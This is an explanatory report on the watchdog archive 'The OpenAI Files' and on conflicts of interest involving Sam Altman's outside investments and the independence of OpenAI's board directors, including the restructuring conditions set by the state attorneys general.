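# The OpenAI Files on Conflicts of Interest among OpenAI's Leaders and Board

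## The archive and its three findings on conflicts of interest

*The OpenAI Files* is an online archive of material about OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Two nonprofit watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published it on 18 June 2025, while OpenAI was preparing to change its legal form (the restructuring). Its four parts cover the restructuring, the integrity of chief executive Sam Altman, the company's transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest among Altman and OpenAI's directors.

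The Midas Project monitors the practices of leading AI companies. Tyler Johnston founded it in early 2024 and was still its only employee in the autumn of 2025. The Tech Oversight Project, whose executive director is Sacha Haworth, monitors large technology companies more broadly. Johnston had been collecting public information about OpenAI for about a year and spent a month turning it into a site of more than 50 pages and 10,000 words, according to Field's launch-day report for the technology news site The Verge, *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works*. According to the launch press release, Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the site has over 200 sources, including testimonies from dozens of former employees.

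Johnston told Field that *The OpenAI Files* was "an archival project" that showed OpenAI as it had been and as it was now, and let readers draw their own conclusions. That describes the method well enough, but the two groups also argue a case in the text around the documents. On the front page they call the restructuring "the final unmasking" of the company, and they go on to propose reforms to its governance and leadership.

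### OpenAI's structure in June 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2019 the nonprofit's board set up a business beneath it, with an unusual limit on profit. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a cap agreed in advance, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, so $10 million could return at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected lower multiples in later rounds. The nonprofit's board controlled the business, and every investor signed an agreement that the mission came first, even at the expense of their stake.

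Under the 2019 terms, only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the capped-profit company at any one time, and only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts. OpenAI thus accepted early on that directors' financial interests could sway their votes. But OpenAI described the rule as applying to stakes in its own partnership, and did not mention directors' stakes in its suppliers.

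This structure was still in force when the archive appeared. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general dated 15 May, OpenAI confirmed that the capped-profit business remained under a nonprofit board that it called "majority independent". But OpenAI planned to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. The original plan would have made the business independent of the nonprofit, but OpenAI abandoned that idea on 5 May after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware (OpenAI, 2025). Under the revised plan, the nonprofit would keep control and own a large block of shares, and "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock" would replace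 the profit caps.

OpenAI told the attorney general that many potential investors had stayed out of recent funding rounds because of its existing structure, and that those who did invest had done so on the condition that the structure change soon. OpenAI presented this as a threat to its mission because it could not build AGI without capital. The two watchdog groups concluded that investors had gained exactly the influence that the 2019 structure was designed to prevent. Either way, the nonprofit's board had to decide whether to lift a limit on private returns, so its members' private interests mattered more than they would in an ordinary business decision.

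### Conflict of interest, self-dealing and indirect interest

A person has a conflict of interest when they make decisions for an organisation and have a private interest that could sway those decisions, whether or not it does. Self-dealing is misconduct in which a person uses a position of trust to make the organisation act for their own gain. An indirect financial interest in OpenAI is a gain from its decisions through a stake in another company rather than through OpenAI shares.

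Suppose a hospital trustee owns a fifth of a laundry firm, and the hospital needs someone to wash its sheets. The trustee owns no part of the hospital, but she will earn more if her firm wins the contract, so she has an indirect financial interest in the hospital's choice. Her conflict of interest exists as soon as the firm bids, even if she is honest and the bid is the lowest. If she tells the other trustees about her stake and recuses herself by leaving the room while they decide, the hospital has dealt with the conflict. She would be self-dealing if she instead hid her stake and pushed the contract through at an inflated price.

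Conflicts of interest and self-dealing also require different evidence. The laundry's share register and its bid are enough to establish the conflict, but to establish self-dealing an investigator would want the minutes of the meeting, the competing bids and the price.

### The wording of the findings

The archive's two makers describe the conflicts section as documenting "potential conflicts of interest". Its summary has three findings, in these words:

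- "OpenAI's nonprofit board has multiple seemingly unaddressed conflicts of interest"
- "CEO Sam Altman downplayed his financial interest in OpenAI"
- "No recusals announced for critical restructuring decision"

The finding on the board concerns how OpenAI defines an independent director. By the watchdogs' account, OpenAI counts directors as independent if they own no OpenAI equity. A director could meet that definition while holding a large investment in a company that profits from a partnership with OpenAI, and the watchdogs complain that the board "appears to overlook" such holdings. The word "appears" is sensible, because OpenAI had told California's attorney general a month earlier that it had strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy after November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and then took him back. Outsiders who knew only that the policy existed could not tell whether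 it dealt with any of these holdings.

The watchdogs compared Altman's earlier claim that he had no personal financial interest in OpenAI with his investments elsewhere. They put his wealth at $1.6 billion and wrote that much of it was in companies that were OpenAI's partners, including Retro Biosciences and Rewind AI. The claim and the investments do not strictly contradict each other, because a person can own no OpenAI shares and still gain from OpenAI's growth. "Downplayed" is therefore a judgement about a statement that may have been accurate about shares but otherwise incomplete. In Filonov's *The OpenAI Files*, a journalist's summary of the archive for the business site Oninvest, the editors added that Forbes estimated Altman's fortune at $1.8 billion on 20 June 2025. Neither total shows what share of the fortune was in companies that dealt with OpenAI, so neither can confirm that it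 was "much" of it.

The finding on recusals is the narrowest of the three and the easiest to misread, because it covers only what OpenAI announced. The company had announced no recusals from the restructuring decision, but directors may have stepped aside without an announcement. In a footnote to its May letter, OpenAI mentioned that Microsoft's nonvoting board observer had stayed out of any part of a meeting that could create a conflict. Microsoft had given up that seat in July 2024, ten months before the letter. A reader of OpenAI's public announcements would not necessarily have known that the observer had sometimes stepped out.

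The findings are also unevenly cautious. The section heading refers to "potential" conflicts and the finding on the board to "seemingly unaddressed" ones, but the text under the finding on recusals opens with "Despite these conflicts", as though the watchdogs had already established them.

### The kind of evidence behind them

Most of the archive compiles existing material. In *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, Nolan (2025) observed in Fortune that much of the information had already appeared in the press over the years. Field listed corporate disclosures, legal complaints, open letters and media reports among the sources. The collection is useful because readers can consider together stakes that reporters uncovered one at a time, years apart, but it does not make any single item more reliable. If several articles rely on the same original report, there are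 also fewer independent sources than the figure of two hundred suggests. Critics of the restructuring chose the sources and had no obligation to look for material in OpenAI's favour.

The watchdogs also drew on confidential conversations with former employees and other people close to the company, according to Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. Readers cannot check these conversations. Field did not connect them with any of the findings on conflicts of interest, so it is unclear whether those findings rely on them or only on published records.

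The list of Altman's holdings is the weakest part of the evidence. Field called it the nonprofits' "best guess" at his portfolio. TechCrunch's launch report, excerpted in *The ‘OpenAI Files’ Push for Oversight in the Race to AGI*, a post by the American credit-union supervisors' association NASCUS, said the list held startups that "might be" among his investments. A company presents this kind of conflict of interest only if Altman held a stake in it and it did business with OpenAI. If both are true, the conflict is real even without evidence of bad behaviour. The watchdogs defined business loosely, counting partnerships, vendor relationships and even potential acquisition talks, which may come to nothing.

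Haworth went much further in the press release, saying that Altman had "engaged in self-dealing" and had repeatedly lied to board members. The same Tech Oversight Project release later mentions only "significant potential conflicts of interest" among board members who were overseeing the restructuring. These are different claims about different people, and Haworth named no transaction to support hers. A list of stakes and business ties can support the claim that Altman had a conflict of interest, but showing self-dealing requires evidence that he took part in a particular OpenAI decision whose terms favoured him at OpenAI's expense.

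The archive does contain an allegation closer to Haworth's. According to Filonov's summary, the watchdogs' section on Altman's integrity repeats an accusation that Altman put personal enrichment first at Y Combinator, the startup investor he ran earlier. But that accusation concerns another organisation and is not evidence about OpenAI's contracts. With the June 2025 material, the watchdogs could defend a claim of "potential conflicts of interest" but not one of "self-dealing".

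### Funding, reception and the subpoenas

The two groups expected questions about their own interests, so they stated on the site of *The OpenAI Files* that no competitor of OpenAI had funded, directed or otherwise helped with the work. They named Elon Musk and five companies, including Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. Musk, who is listed first, left OpenAI's board in 2018, later founded the rival company xAI, and was suing OpenAI to stop its conversion. Filonov began his summary by asking who was behind the site, since it had appeared just as relations between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, were close to breaking down. The statement rules out competitors as donors but doesn't name the actual donors. The Midas Project describes itself as a tax-exempt nonprofit that relies on donations from the public.

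When the archive came out, OpenAI declined to comment to Field, and its representatives did not respond to Nolan. The company did not contest the findings or say which of the business relationships on the watchdogs' list existed, though it was the only company that could have done so.

OpenAI subpoenaed makers of the archive as part of its defence against Musk's lawsuit. On 19 August 2025 a process server came to Johnston's home, and two 15-page subpoenas followed by email, one for the Midas Project and one for Johnston personally. Field reported that OpenAI used them to demand the identity of every funder, the date and amount of each contribution, and all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance and structure. At least seven nonprofits disclosed receiving subpoenas from OpenAI. The Tech Oversight Project had not reported one by October 2025.

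Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, publicly defended the subpoenas. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he said the company was looking for potential conflicts of interest and ties to competitors, roughly what its critics had asked about its board. The question was legitimate, because a donor with a grudge could influence which facts a watchdog collects or omits, though not whether Altman owned a stake in a given company. However, the evidence for a link to Musk was thin. Kwon said groups such as the Midas Project were included because they seemed to oppose the restructuring and could in theory have Musk's backing. Johnston replied that the group's tax filing showed income of less than $75,000 in the previous year, and he told Field that Musk would have to be "very thrifty" if he were funding it.

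James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, thought it "really hard" to see how the requests were relevant to the lawsuit. In August, a judge in the case said the court was reconsidering an earlier decision to let OpenAI seek some of this material, after seeing how much the company was asking for. When Field's report appeared in October, Johnston had so far avoided handing over everything OpenAI wanted. He had also tried to buy legal insurance for the Midas Project, but every insurer turned him down, at least one explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

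## Altman's stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI

The second finding in The OpenAI Files is that Altman downplayed his financial interest in OpenAI. That holds only if his claim to have no such interest referred to more than shares, and if the value of his other companies depends on what OpenAI does.

### Equity and financial interest

Altman's best-known statement on his financial interests was only about equity in OpenAI. On 16 May 2023, when Senator John Kennedy pressed him on his pay at a Senate subcommittee hearing (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2023), Altman testified that he earned enough for health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI. "I'm doing this because I love it," he added, according to Fox News. A month later, he said he did not need equity because he already had "enough money" (Robison, *Sam Altman says he doesn’t need equity in $27 billion OpenAI*,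 2023).

Altman's statement about equity has held up, since three years later he still owned no direct equity in OpenAI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). But by the time of the hearing he had an outside stake that OpenAI could make more valuable. He had put $375 million into the fusion company Helion Energy in 2021, and he later testified that in late 2022 he had asked OpenAI's board to explore working with it. Kennedy had asked about pay, so Altman was not dodging a question about his investments. His broader claim of no financial interest is harder to defend, because it would also cover indirect interests.

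Altman's lack of equity meant that he could not profit directly, as a shareholder, when OpenAI lifted its profit caps, but it also removes a safeguard in deals with suppliers. If OpenAI overpaid a supplier by $100 million and its chief executive owned 30% of that supplier, he would gain up to $30 million. If he also owned 5% of OpenAI, he would lose about $5 million on those shares, but without them he would lose nothing. Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), an account of a Wall Street Journal investigation, noted that boards of public companies typically restrict top executives' outside investments and pay them partly in shares. OpenAI paid Altman a salary of $66,000 in 2024.

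### The OpenAI Startup Fund

The OpenAI Startup Fund, launched in 2021, invests in young companies such as Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. OpenAI marketed the fund as something like a corporate venture arm, but Altman owned it, raised the money from outside partners and made the investment decisions, according to NDTV. The fund was investing $175 million from OpenAI's partners, including Microsoft, and none from OpenAI itself. A regulatory filing of 29 March 2024 recorded the transfer of control from Altman to Ian Hathaway, a partner at the fund.

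Two months after the filing, Helen Toner said on a podcast that Altman had not told the board that he owned the fund, even while he claimed to have no financial interest in OpenAI (Fortune, 2024). Toner was one of the directors who had voted to dismiss him in November 2023. OpenAI had already said that the arrangement was temporary and "involved no personal investment or financial interest from Sam", according to Quartz.

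Both accounts can be true. A general partner usually takes a share of a fund's profits, but if OpenAI's statement is accurate, Altman controlled this fund without profiting from it. His ownership would then not disprove his claim about financial interest. Toner's complaint about disclosure would still stand, because directors who do not know that their chief executive owns a fund cannot ask whether he profits from it. She was a party to the dispute over his dismissal, but OpenAI's statement did not address what the board had known.

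### How much of his wealth is in OpenAI's partners

Estimates of Altman's wealth vary widely, partly because they measure different things. The watchdogs' $1.6 billion was an estimate of his net worth. In June 2024 the Wall Street Journal estimated that he controlled at least $2.8 billion in holdings across hundreds of startups, according to Quartz. Net worth is calculated after subtracting debts, and Altman has borrowed from JPMorgan against his startup shares. An investor can also control shares that belong partly to other people. Most of the companies are private and have no market price, so an estimate may rest on a funding round a year or more old. Forbes put his net worth at $4 billion in May 2026.

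The trial of Musk's lawsuit produced better evidence of the size of Altman's stakes in OpenAI's partners. On 12 May 2026, Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the court a document that listed nine companies that had done business with OpenAI and gave the value of Altman's stakes on 31 December 2025. Reuters published the values of four stakes and reported that Altman had sold his stake in a fifth company. The last column of the table compares the document with the six companies that Field named from the archive's list in June 2025.

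| Company | Business | Altman's stake, end of 2025 | Named by Field in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion Energy | Fusion power | $1.7 billion | Yes |
| Stripe | Financial software | $633 million | Yes |
| Retro Biosciences | Anti-ageing medicine | $258 million | Yes |
| Cerebras | AI chips | $3.2 million | No |
| Reddit | Social media | Sold | Yes |
| Degree (Lattice) | Staff-management software | – | No |
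| Humane | AI devices | – | No |
| Software Applications | AI software | – | No |
| Trialspark (Formation Bio) | AI-based drug development | – | No |

The four published values add up to about $2.6 billion, or roughly 65% of the Forbes estimate. The comparison is rough because the dates differ and Forbes may have subtracted debts, but it supports the watchdogs' claim that "much" of Altman's wealth was in OpenAI's partners. Their examples, Retro and Rewind AI, support the claim less well. Retro accounts for about a tenth of the $2.6 billion, compared with about two-thirds for Helion, and Rewind AI is not in the document.

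Four of Field's six companies appear in the document, but Rewind and the chip startup Rain AI do not. This is a reasonable result for a list that Field called a "best guess", though the six were only her examples from a longer list and don't show how accurate the whole list is. A company missing from the document may still have had dealings with OpenAI, depending on what counts as doing business.

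The document also leaves out deals that Altman sought but did not complete. In the summer of 2025 he proposed to the rocket maker Stoke Space that OpenAI buy it or take a controlling stake. His family office, Hydrazine, had already invested in Stoke. The Journal first reported that connection in April 2026, when the talks were no longer active. Altman also has holdings that could gain from the AI boom without any contract with OpenAI. *The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI's Sam Altman Rich*, the Journal's 2024 investigation (as copied on nhac.vn), mentions Exowatt, which works on clean energy for data centres, and Apex Security, which aims to sell security software to companies that use products like ChatGPT.

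### Helion

Helion, which has no revenue, is trying to build the first nuclear fusion power plant. Altman testified that he first invested in 2015, the year he became its chairman, though the Journal dated his stake to 2014. In 2021 he contributed $375 million of a $500 million funding round. Helion (2025) announced that he also took part in a January 2025 round that valued the company at $5.425 billion. He confirmed in court that he owned roughly a third of Helion, according to GeekWire.

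OpenAI first signed an agreement with Helion in 2024. Altman testified that the agreement gave OpenAI an opportunity to buy power in the future and that OpenAI had never bought or received any. He said he had recused himself from the deal on both sides.

He later proposed a much larger commitment. According to the Journal's April 2026 report, as relayed by Business Today, Helion was behind on its promises of a breakthrough and short of cash. It hoped to raise $1 billion, and Altman proposed that OpenAI supply about half at a valuation of around $35 billion, more than six times the previous one. Employees who reviewed the proposal doubted that the technology would work, and some avoided the internal channel for discussing it because they feared their messages could become evidence in court. The House Oversight Committee (2026) repeated the main figures in a letter to Altman, but it took them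 from the Journal, so the letter does not independently confirm them.

Altman's $1.7 billion stake is about 31% of the company's $5.425 billion valuation, close to the one-third stake he confirmed in court. The table applies that percentage to each valuation. This is a simplified calculation that ignores dilution, the fall in an owner's percentage when a company issues new shares.

| Valuation of Helion | Occasion | Value of a 31% stake |
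|---|---|---|
| $5.4 billion | Funding round, January 2025 | $1.7 billion |
| $15.5 billion | Funding round, June 2026 | $4.9 billion |
| $35 billion | Proposal to OpenAI, 2026 | $11 billion |

OpenAI's $500 million would have bought about 1.4% of Helion, while the value of Altman's stake would have risen by about $9 billion on paper. Dilution from a $1 billion round would have changed this little, because the new shares would have been only about 3% of the company. But the $9 billion estimate is probably too high for other reasons. After the June 2026 round, the Journal put his stake at no less than $4.1 billion, according to Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a hostile Chinese account of the Journal's reporting. That implies a share of about 26%, which at $35 billion would be worth roughly $9 billion in total. The estimate also assumes that every share is worth what the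 newest investors paid, and Altman could hardly have sold a third of a company without revenue at that price.

OpenAI declined to invest but acquired the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power from Helion by 2035, about the output of 25 Hoover Dams. During the talks, a person familiar with them described terms that began with 12.5% of Helion's production and 5 gigawatts by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI bets on Altman-backed fusion startup* (2026). Microsoft's 2023 contract with Helion is for 50 megawatts, a thousandth of the 2035 figure. No private company had yet reached scientific breakeven, a step toward producing more energy than a fusion machine consumes.

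A right to buy power from Helion may make sense for OpenAI, which needs electricity and risks little if Helion never delivers. Helion benefits much sooner, because it can show investors that a large customer is waiting, and Business Today reported that it cited the contract in talks with prospective investors. Altman can therefore gain from the agreement years before OpenAI receives any electricity, even if Helion never supplies it.

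On 4 June 2026 Helion (2026) announced that it had raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion. It did not name Altman or OpenAI among the investors. Thrive Capital, an investor in OpenAI with close ties to Altman, led the round, and SoftBank took part through its Vision Fund 2. Altman had earlier asked SoftBank to back Helion while SoftBank was finalising a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. Some of the money therefore came from firms with their own reasons to stay on good terms with him. But Lux Capital, Lightspeed and others invested at the same valuation, and Helion had also reported technical progress, including its highest plasma temperature yet, more than 150 million degrees Celsius. It is impossible to tell how much OpenAI's contract contributed to the tripling of Helion's value.

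### Retro Biosciences

Altman is the biggest investor in Retro Biosciences, which works on slowing ageing. OpenAI and Retro developed an AI model together for designing proteins, and their collaboration became public in January 2025. OpenAI said no money changed hands, according to an MIT Technology Review report excerpted by the Lifeboat Foundation (2025).

The conflict of interest remains even though the absence of payment rules out an inflated price, because Retro benefited from OpenAI's valuable researchers and computers. The magazine pointed out that association with OpenAI could also help Retro hire staff and raise funds. Joe Betts-Lacroix, Retro's chief executive, did not answer the magazine's questions about whether the company was raising money at the time. OpenAI may have had good reasons of its own for the project, such as the chance to test its methods on a hard biological problem.

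The $258 million in the court document is the value of Altman's stake about eleven months after the collaboration became public. Without a comparable figure from before then, it is impossible to tell how much value, if any, the collaboration added.

### Rain AI

Rain AI started in 2017 with a design for chips that would do AI calculations close to their memory, saving the time and power other chips spend moving data back and forth. Altman invested in an early funding round in 2018. In 2019, OpenAI signed a non-binding letter of intent to spend $51 million on Rain's chips once they were available, according to The Information, a technology news site.

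OpenAI never bought any of Rain's chips. A person with knowledge of the agreement told The Information that it depended on a successful pilot of the chips. Rain later looked for a buyer but found none, and almost all its employees left. OpenAI considered buying the company but bought only some of its patents.

Altman's stake was not enough to secure OpenAI's money for Rain, even though $51 million is small beside OpenAI's other commitments. OpenAI kept to a condition that protected it. The conflict of interest still existed in 2019, when OpenAI signed a letter that Rain could have shown to other investors. Rain failed without selling OpenAI any chips, which is evidence against self-dealing in this case but not against the watchdogs' more modest claim. The watchdogs had less reason to treat Rain as a current partner. Field's 2025 report described the listed companies as having overlapping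 business with OpenAI at that time, but the chip order had come to nothing.

### Cerebras and the size of a contract

OpenAI's contract with the chip maker Cerebras is far larger than anything it offered Rain. Molo questioned Altman in court about a computing deal worth $10 billion, and Fortune (2026) valued the multi-year agreement announced in January 2026 at more than $20 billion. Altman's stake in Cerebras was worth $3.2 million at the end of 2025, about 0.03% of $10 billion.

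Altman's gain from any such decision is roughly his share of the company multiplied by the resulting change in the company's value. The contract price matters only to the extent that it changes that value. Altman owned about 31% of Helion, and OpenAI's proposed investment would have helped change Helion's valuation by almost $30 billion, even though OpenAI had not yet bought any electricity from it. He owned 89,373 shares of Cerebras, a tiny fraction of the company.

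Cerebras went public on 14 May 2026 at $185 a share, and trading opened at $350, Oninvest reported. By the close of the first day, Altman's holding was worth about $27.6 million, according to Newcomer, a gain of about $24 million since December. OpenAI's order probably contributed to the rise. Two customers in the United Arab Emirates had accounted for 86% of Cerebras's sales in 2025, so a large American buyer made the company look less fragile, although Cerebras had yet to record any revenue from the deal. OpenAI also stood to receive about 11% of Cerebras as it bought computing capacity, so it too would gain from a higher share price.

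The $24 million is several hundred times Altman's annual salary but well under 1% of his estimated fortune. It creates a real conflict of interest, though a far smaller one than Helion does. The conflict from Stripe falls between the two. Altman's $633 million stake in Stripe is the second largest in the court document, but Stripe sells payment services to many businesses, so a contract with OpenAI is unlikely to change its value as much as one could change Helion's.

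## Whether OpenAI's directors are independent

Altman runs OpenAI, so he cannot be an independent director. OpenAI depends on the rest of the board to judge the terms of any deal with one of his companies. An expert quoted by Fortune (2024) said that regulators often defer to a nonprofit board's business judgement if its transactions do not involve conflicts of interest. The board has a weaker claim to that deference if its other members also have conflicts.

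### OpenAI's definition

The OpenAI Files says that OpenAI defines independent directors as those without OpenAI equity. In 2023, OpenAI's web page on its structure described the board as majority independent and added that independent directors held no equity in OpenAI. That may have been the whole definition, or OpenAI may also have judged these directors independent on other grounds. The page gave no other grounds, so the watchdogs' reading was reasonable.

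The watchdogs complained about directors' investments in OpenAI's partners. A test based on equity in OpenAI would miss those investments, and it would also miss a director whose own company buys from OpenAI or competes with it.

The watchdogs' summary, as reposted on chachara.club, names only one director, Altman. Their full conflicts section covers at least three more: Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by a group that had campaigned against the restructuring, cites that section as evidence of these directors' ties.

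### Taylor, D'Angelo and Ogunlesi

Taylor became chair of OpenAI's board in the agreement that brought Altman back in November 2023. Three months later, he and the former Google executive Clay Bavor launched Sierra, which builds AI chatbots for businesses. Fortune (2024) reported that Sierra had already raised $110 million. Taylor is Sierra's chief executive, and its chatbots use OpenAI's models. Sierra would therefore gain if OpenAI cut its prices, and could lose customers if OpenAI sold its own customer-service product.

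Taylor saw no inherent conflict between the two roles and promised to recuse himself wherever they might overlap. The venture capitalist Reid Hoffman had been more cautious, giving up his seat on OpenAI's board in 2023 to avoid the perception of a conflict with other AI startups he was involved in.

D'Angelo is chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site. Its Poe service offers chatbots from several companies and is a major OpenAI customer, according to Not For Private Gain. Like Taylor, D'Angelo runs a business that depends on OpenAI's prices and product plans. He also sits on the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model. The committee had four members after the restructuring, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview with Tyler Whitmer of Not For Private Gain. If the committee delays a model, Poe gets it later. But D'Angelo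 voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, when Poe already offered OpenAI's models, so the commercial tie did not stop him from opposing the chief executive.

Ogunlesi's tie differs because he invests in infrastructure that AI companies need. *OpenAI*, an organisation chart by Palazzolo and Muppidi for The Information, lists his posts at Global Infrastructure Partners and its owner, BlackRock. Global Infrastructure Partners is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. OpenAI's decisions about how much computing capacity to rent, and from whom, could affect the value of such data centres, but *Not For Private Gain* identified no contract between the fund and OpenAI. Without one, Ogunlesi's interest is in the growth of the whole industry. If the fund leased a data centre to OpenAI, he would have a more direct conflict of interest, similar to Altman's with Helion.

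### The stock exchanges' tests

OpenAI may sell shares to the public in 2027. The main American exchanges, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and Nasdaq, normally require a majority of directors to be independent under the exchange's own rules. Each exchange requires the board to judge whether a director has a relationship that would undermine their independence. Each also sets payment limits, and a director whose company exceeds them cannot count as independent, whatever the board thinks. The table shows how the limits apply when a director's company is a customer of OpenAI.

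| Test | General standard | Most the director's company can pay OpenAI in a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 wording | No OpenAI equity | No limit |
| NYSE | No material relationship with the listed company | $1 million or 2% of the director's company's revenue, whichever is greater |
| Nasdaq | No relationship that would interfere with independent judgement | $200,000 or 5% of OpenAI's revenue, whichever is greater |

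The percentages apply to different companies' revenue, so a director can fail the NYSE test and pass Nasdaq's. Suppose a director runs a startup with revenue of $100 million that pays OpenAI $5 million a year for its models. The NYSE limit is 2% of the startup's revenue, or $2 million, so the director would not be independent. Nasdaq's limit is 5% of the revenue of the company receiving the money, which is OpenAI. If OpenAI's revenue were $20 billion, the startup could pay it up to $1 billion, and the director would pass.

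For Taylor and D'Angelo, the NYSE result therefore depends on how much Sierra and Quora pay OpenAI each year as a share of their own revenue. Neither company has published that figure. Since both sell products that run on AI models, payments above 2% of revenue are quite possible. The payments would almost certainly stay below Nasdaq's limit.

Neither limit would work well for Ogunlesi. The payment rules concern a director's own employer or a company that he controls or helps to run, but OpenAI could make large payments to a data-centre company in which Ogunlesi's employer had invested. OpenAI's board would have to assess that relationship under the general standard.

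OpenAI's 2023 wording on owning its shares was stricter than the exchanges' rules. The NYSE is mainly concerned with independence from management and does not treat even a large shareholding as disqualifying in itself. However, OpenAI had no published rule about the business relationships that the exchanges limit.

Even if OpenAI listed its shares, it might not have to follow the exchanges' rule that most directors be independent. Both exchanges exempt a company if a single holder has more than half of the votes for its directors. The OpenAI Foundation has the sole power to appoint directors of OpenAI Group PBC, so the company could probably claim this exemption if the Foundation kept that power after the share sale.

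### The attorneys general's conditions

OpenAI must have a majority of independent directors because the attorneys general of California and Delaware made it a condition of the restructuring in October 2025. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, the attorneys general acknowledged concerns about conflicts of interest and board independence when they approved the restructuring.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) quotes the new definition, under which independent directors of the PBC cannot be employees or managers and must have "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment". This covers customers, suppliers and outside investments as well as shares. Four months after the archive appeared, OpenAI had accepted a definition broad enough to meet the watchdogs' main objection.

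The standard's weakness is that the directors apply it to one another, since a director meets it "in the determination of the PBC Board". Not For Private Gain objected to this at once, pointing out that OpenAI already called some directors independent despite relationships that could bias them. Boards of listed companies make similar judgements, but the exchanges' payment limits restrict what they can decide. The attorneys general's definition has no equivalent limits.

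OpenAI also agreed to:

- maintain corporate governance guidelines and conflict-of-interest policies;
- set up committees for audit and risk, compensation, and nominations and governance, composed only of independent directors;
- give directors who serve on both boards annual training on their duties to each;
- have at least one director, besides the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, who sits only on the nonprofit's board within a year.

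The last two conditions address a conflict within OpenAI itself. Almost all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the board of the PBC, which they are supposed to oversee. As directors of the nonprofit, they owe their duty to its mission and the public, but as directors of the PBC, they must also consider shareholders' interests, except on safety and security. Shareholders can also remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain says shareholders could use this power against directors they consider too focused on the mission.

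In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that the three committees existed or of who sat on them. OpenAI had also not published the details of its conflict-of-interest policy. A list of committee members would be especially useful because it would identify at least some of the directors the board considers independent. The group asked OpenAI to publish that list in its first annual report on its mission, along with the standard the board uses to judge independence.

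### Six directors out of ten

The same September assessment found that six of the nonprofit's ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Four were Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo and Ogunlesi. The others were David Vélez, who leads the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who leads the bank BNY. Nubank and BNY are OpenAI customers, and OpenAI profiles them on its website. Vélez and Vince joined the two boards in July 2026. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) linked their appointments to the possible share sale.

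The group behind the assessment is not neutral. Fortune reported that it had organised an open letter in which more than 30 people, including nine former OpenAI employees, urged the two attorneys general to intervene in the restructuring. The assessment relies on the archive for the older ties, so it does not independently confirm them. The evidence on the two banks is stronger because it comes from OpenAI. The group conceded that OpenAI met the majority requirement under a narrow definition, since Altman was the only director who worked for the company, but rated it "potentially noncompliant" because of the other ties.

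The rating depends on whether the PBC's board counts a few of its members as independent. The board had nine members in September 2026, so it needed five independent directors for a majority. Altman could not be one of them. Not For Private Gain listed no commercial ties for Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone or Nicole Seligman. If all three qualified, OpenAI needed only two of Taylor, D'Angelo, Ogunlesi, Vélez and Vince.

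The two bankers would probably be enough to give OpenAI an independent majority under the exchanges' payment limits. A bank with revenue of $10 billion could pay OpenAI $200 million a year without exceeding the NYSE limit, far more than most companies would spend on AI models. The July appointments therefore added two directors with commercial ties but probably made an independent majority easier to reach. On these assumptions, OpenAI could meet the requirement even if Taylor, D'Angelo and Ogunlesi all failed to qualify as independent.

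### How much a customer relationship matters

A bank that uses ChatGPT and an investor in OpenAI's suppliers present different kinds of problem, but they count equally in a tally of directors' ties. Directors who understand AI, data centres or finance have usually learned about them by working in those industries, and a board without such people would find it harder to question Altman. If buying OpenAI's products disqualified a company's leaders from the board, the leaders of a large share of American businesses might also be ineligible.

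The owner of a customer also has less to gain from most of OpenAI's decisions than the owner of a supplier. If a director owns 20% of a company that spends $10 million a year on OpenAI's models, a 10% price cut would save the company $1 million a year, and the director's share would be $200,000. By contrast, the investment that Altman proposed in Helion could have added billions of dollars to the value of his stake.

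This defence works better for Vélez and Vince than for Taylor and D'Angelo. OpenAI is unlikely to put a large bank out of business, but it could launch a product that competes directly with Sierra or Poe. If the company in the example lost $1 billion in value as a result, the director's stake would fall by $200 million, a thousand times the gain from the price cut. Taylor and D'Angelo would have a serious conflict of interest in deciding whether to launch such a product, even if their companies pay OpenAI very little.

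*The OpenAI Files* argues that OpenAI's leaders should be held to an "unusually high" standard because of the importance of its mission, and that they should be carefully vetted for conflicts of interest. This standard is higher than the stock exchanges', so a director could pass every payment test and still not meet it.

### The second nonprofit-only director

When Not For Private Gain completed its assessment, Zico Kolter, the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, was the only director who served solely on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had until 28 October 2026, a year after the restructuring, to appoint another such director.

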